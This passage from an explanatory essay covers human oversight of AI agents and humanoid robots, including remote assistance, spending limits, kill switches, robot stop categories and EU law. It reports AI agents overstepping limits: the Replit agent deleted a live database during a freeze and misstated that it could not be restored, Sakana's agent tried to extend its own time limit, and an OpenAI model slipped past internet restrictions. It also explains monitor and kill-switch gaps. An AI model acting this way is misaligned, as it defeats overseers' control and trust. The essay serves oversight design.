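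Advice works better than direct control over a slow connection. If a colleague walks in front of a humanoid after the remote worker has suggested a route, the robot can wait until she has passed, whereas a worker controlling its legs directly would have to see her and react in time. But advice works only when the robot has the skill to carry it out. Telling a robot to put a bin on the upper shelf is little use if it can't get its fingers under the rim, so humanoids will probably need direct takeover for difficult handling for some time.

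A remote agent can also give wrong advice. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has been investigating the case. The car prompted a remote agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. It didn't hit anyone.

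The preliminary findings don't explain the agent's mistake. Markey's office suggested that the agent may have seen an outdated picture, but the agent may also have misread a current one. The case shows that a machine is least able to reject advice when it asks about something it can't judge for itself. A humanoid that asks "Is the person behind me clear?" would have the same problem. It should keep checking with its own sensors after it gets an answer, and move slowly enough to stop if the answer is wrong.

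### A good call for help

Most participants in the tunnel study preferred the robot to ask for help, and novices especially so. A short question is quick to answer, but an operator who hasn't been watching also needs enough context to answer it correctly. A humanoid that can't get a bin onto a shelf might send this:

| The operator needs | Message |
|---|---|
| The scene | Aisle 4. Standing still with a 14 kg bin at chest height. One person 3 metres behind the robot. |
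| What the robot has tried | Pushed the bin onto shelf B twice. It stopped 10 cm short both times. |
| What is uncertain | Something may be blocking the shelf, or the bin may be too long. The cameras can't see the back. |
| How long it can wait | Can hold the bin for 40 seconds, then will lower it to the floor. |

The message should open with a live picture and a few seconds of video from the last attempt, so the worker can see the problem. The record of attempts keeps him from suggesting a third push. The uncertainty gives him something specific to find out, perhaps by asking the packer to look behind the shelf.

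How long each robot can wait determines which call the operator should answer first. If a robot can wait 40 seconds and his takeovers usually last 25, he has 15 seconds to spare. If two robots call at once, he might have time for only one. Each robot should use its battery, motor temperatures and grip to calculate how long it can wait, and choose a fallback that it can complete without him. If the packer steps into the space where the robot plans to put the bin, the robot has to update the message and find another place.

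A request for help also has to reach someone who can deal with it. Waymo sends each request to a human agent trained in that kind of problem, and Tesla's software assigns requests from a queue. A warehouse could send questions about blocked shelves to any worker on duty, but reserve direct control of a loaded robot for people who regularly practise it.

A robot can't request help with a mistake it hasn't detected, such as the long route in the tunnel study. An operator therefore still needs to check robots that haven't requested help, as a developer does with agents that seem fine.

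## Limits, stop controls and later review

A supervisor who spot-checks the robots and agents that seem fine will still miss most of what they do. For the rest, an organisation needs measures that work when nobody is watching. These measures still depend on someone's understanding, but mostly before the work starts or after it has stopped:

| Measure | What the supervisor must understand | When |
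|---|---|---|
| Limit | How much a normal job changes, and the worst the machine could do within the limit | Before the work starts |
| Enforced pause | Why the machine paused and what it has already done | During the pause |
| Reversible action | What undoing it would restore, what that would lose, and how long undoing stays possible | Before the action, and again before undoing it |
| Automatic stop | What triggers it and what it leaves half-finished | Before the work starts, and before restarting |
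| Later review | Whether the method was sound, as well as the result | Before anyone relies on the result |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million while its staff tried to work out what was going wrong. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure in detail.

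A Knight program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code for the program, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The setting that switched on the new code had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the missed server. Power Peg used to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted those shares and hadn't retested the rest of Power Peg.

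On August 1, 212 customer orders triggered the old code. It kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded, and about 4 million trades went through in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The screen they were watching didn't display the limit or raise an alert, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the position came from.

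In Endsley's terms, Knight's staff perceived the problem but did not comprehend it. They apparently suspected the new code, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

An automatic limit could have blocked further orders before anyone diagnosed the fault. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a $2 million limit would have taken effect in about a second. That may be too strict for an account with other uses, but a $100 million limit would have taken effect in about 40 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

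### A deletion too fast to interrupt

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. By his public account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted the live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

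Knight's staff had 45 minutes and couldn't find the cause, so a better display might have saved the firm a great deal of money. Lemkin could easily see what had happened, but only after the data was gone. He needed something to block the command before it ran, because his freeze was only an instruction to the agent and the software didn't enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

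The damage also differed in how reversible it was. Knight couldn't simply take back its trades, because other investors were on the other side of them.

### Setting limits and keeping a way back

A limit on each action can fail to stop a large number of small ones. Knight capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders that caused the trouble, and it wouldn't have stopped a huge number of orders at normal prices. If the developer at the online shop limits her gift-card agent to 500 deletions per command, the agent could still delete all 1,840 records with four commands. A limit of 500 deletions a day would stop it after the first command.

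To choose that number, she has to know before the agent starts how many records a normal clean-up removes. She also has to accept the worst case within the limit, here the loss of 500 customers' gift cards. If losing even one would be too many, the agent's account shouldn't have permission to delete live records.

The agent also mustn't be able to change its own limit. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of an agent for automating research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

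A humanoid's limits might include a top speed, a maximum load and areas it may not enter. The warehouse worker has to know which aisles fill with people at the end of a shift before he decides where the robot can go.

Being able to undo an action helps a supervisor who notices a mistake late. If the shop's software hid deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, the developer could bring back the gift cards without losing newer orders. Restoring the backup would lose those orders. She needs to know which method she has and to test it on a copy beforehand, because the agent may be wrong about whether it works.

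A delay leaves time to cancel some actions that would otherwise be permanent. An email to 4,000 customers can be held for ten minutes before it goes out, but this only helps if a person or a program checks it in that time. A humanoid can undo fewer of its mistakes. It can move a bin that it put on the wrong shelf, but it can't repair bottles that broke when it dropped the bin.

### Pauses that don't wait for a diagnosis

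Besides approval requests, an organisation can use pauses triggered by time, the amount of work done or a warning sign. OpenAI describes an automatic monitor that checks everything an agent has done in a long session, not just its latest action, for signs that it is getting around one of the user's restrictions. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

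Checking the whole session makes sense because each step may seem harmless by itself. But the user returns to a stopped agent with little idea of what led to the pause. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. The alert should therefore name the restriction, show the steps that triggered it and list any changes that have already taken effect.

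People also need to know what to do if they can't tell whether an alert is real. In August 2026 OpenAI set out a rule that teams should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. Under a rule like this, staff can act before they find the cause, whereas Knight's staff tried to find it first. Thirty minutes is still far too long for a fast system like Knight's, whose whole failure lasted only 45 minutes.

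### Halting a software agent

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. An agent taking two actions a second could take 70 more in that time.

A single coding agent is usually slower than that. It would complete about seven steps in 35 seconds at the typical step length and speed in the logs Zhu and colleagues studied. But one job can run many agents, and a single step can delete a database.

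*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the delay. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job's identification number still has permission. A stop order withdraws that permission, but the system temporarily stores the results of these checks to cope with the volume of requests, so a job can continue for up to 35 seconds after its permission is withdrawn. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

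In OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs, the permission check happens outside the job, so the stop doesn't depend on the job's own code. If the central system fails, every job loses permission to run. Some work is lost, but this is safer than letting jobs run with no way to stop them. OpenAI has separate ways to shut down the models that customers use.

The 35 seconds start only once someone or something has decided to stop the job. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a way to reach an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that monitoring software detected this and a person acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. At two actions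 a second, that would be enough time for 18,000 actions, so deciding faster could matter much more than shortening the 35-second stop.

Stopping the model may not stop everything it started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying program can keep running without further output from the model. If the gift-card agent had already started a script to delete records one by one, the script could continue after the model stopped. Stopping the agent's work completely would also require ending the script and withdrawing the agent's access to the database.

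A sudden stop can also leave data inconsistent. If the agent is halfway through moving gift-card balances to a new table, some customers might have two balances and others none. Databases can avoid this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Before the developer restarts the agent, she needs to know which groups of changes finished. Otherwise, the agent might repeat a refund or email the same customers twice.

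### Bringing a humanoid to a stop

A halted program just waits, but a humanoid that loses power can fall. If its joints go limp, its knees fold. If brakes lock the joints instead, the robot stays up only if its weight is above its feet at that moment, which is often not the case in the middle of a step.

For a rigid robot of the average height given earlier, 163 cm, the angle of lean doubles about every quarter of a second once the fall is under way. It would soon be too late to stop the fall by turning the power back on.

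The international standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest, but leaves the power on.

For a humanoid, a category 0 stop risks a fall. A category 2 stop can leave it standing, but it may still take a sudden step to keep its balance. Category 1 is usually the most useful, though for a humanoid that is lifting a bin it would take several movements:

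1. Stop the hands from moving towards anyone and draw the bin close to the body.
2. Put down any raised foot, so that both feet support the weight.
3. Crouch and lower the bin to the floor.
4. Settle into a position that the robot can hold without power, such as kneeling.
5. Lock the joints and cut the power.

All this could take several seconds, so the robot will still be moving after the worker presses the button. He and the packer need to know this in advance, or one of them may step in to grab the bin. The robot could flash a light while it stops and show a steady one when it is safe to approach.

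The right sequence also depends on the emergency. If an arm has pinned someone against a shelf, the robot should release the pressure first, since locking the joints could keep the person trapped. If the fault is in the software that controls balance, a controlled stop may not work. The worker therefore needs a way to cut the power as a last resort, and should learn beforehand which button starts a controlled stop and which cuts the power.

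### Reviewing the work in a biology laboratory

None of these measures would catch an agent's mistakes if the agent stayed within its limits. Passi and Singh studied this problem in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary scientific tasks. The researchers set up a task, let an agent run without watching it continuously, and then examine the results and the trace.

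In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging those. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

In an invented example, three flies move at 10, 12 and 14 millimetres a second, and an agent that takes the middle speed instead of calculating the average still gets the correct answer, 12. If the third fly moves at 29 instead, the correct average is 17, but the agent still reports 12. Someone who checked only the first result would have trusted the agent to get the second one right.

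Checking how AI agents reached an answer takes much longer than checking the answer. Passi and Singh describe how Magentic-One, a team of five agents, exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about US presidents' birthplaces. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read at average speed.

To monitor the agent, the laboratory chose a few signs that would reveal a serious mistake. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so the researcher plots both and checks that the lines rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot doesn't reveal every error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others 1. An agent that mixes them up can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

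The team also debated how much guidance to give an agent before it starts. With short instructions, the agent had to choose more of the method itself. Longer ones gave it intermediate steps and ready-made code, but the researchers worried that this gave away the solution. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions, but the long ones made it generate more text, which cost more.

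This fieldwork explains well why checking answers isn't enough. It is less useful for understanding live monitoring, because the team mostly examined finished runs, and they didn't measure how many mistakes each practice caught. The researchers were also testing the agents, so they had more reason to look for faults than someone working to a deadline.

A review should also lead to changes beyond the fault it found. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system or the way people work. Knight missed a chance for systemic oversight in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but didn't consider broadly whether its other systems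 could send faulty orders too. Knight later paid $12 million to settle SEC charges over the 2012 failure (SEC, 2013).

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws require some of these measures. Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It would cover an agent that ranks an online shop's job applicants, but normally not a coding agent that repairs the shop's checkout.

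Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
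- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "safe state" rule out stopping a robot in a way that creates a new danger. Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

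The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, is more specific about robots. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs its essential safety functions without constant involvement from an operator. A humanoid that walks around a warehouse by itself would presumably count, though the regulation doesn't mention humanoids.

Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function through which a person monitors it remotely but not continuously. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them to present or impending dangers that need a response. It must allow the supervisor only to start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine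 moves and works, directly or on a screen, and the machine's protective devices are operating. The machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is inactive.

These rules allow little steering of a humanoid's arms through the supervisory function. A company that also wants teleoperation would need to treat it as a separate mode with its own controls and safeguards.

### Can people do what the law expects?

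Critics object that people may not be able to carry out such duties. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that effective oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, and that poorly arranged oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. Passi and Singh call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term, named after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

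The evidence on attention supports the objection. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command that was in front of them. Under Article 14, supervisors should remain aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily protect them from it.

The main reply is that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for supplying a system that people can oversee. It doesn't order a supervisor to be vigilant for eight hours. If capable, trained people can't keep up, the design is at fault, and the provider might have to add limits, slow the system down or narrow what it does. Passi and Singh reach a similar position without relying on the law. They want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and organisations to settle who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun.

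The reply is right about who should carry the burden, but it depends on someone testing whether the design works. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of faults a supervisor should catch, or how quickly, so a provider could add a stop button and a long manual and claim to have met the requirement. A trial with planted faults would be much better evidence. If trained supervisors using the finished product missed most of the faults, the provider would have to show that its limits and automatic stops could contain the damage without the supervisors' help.
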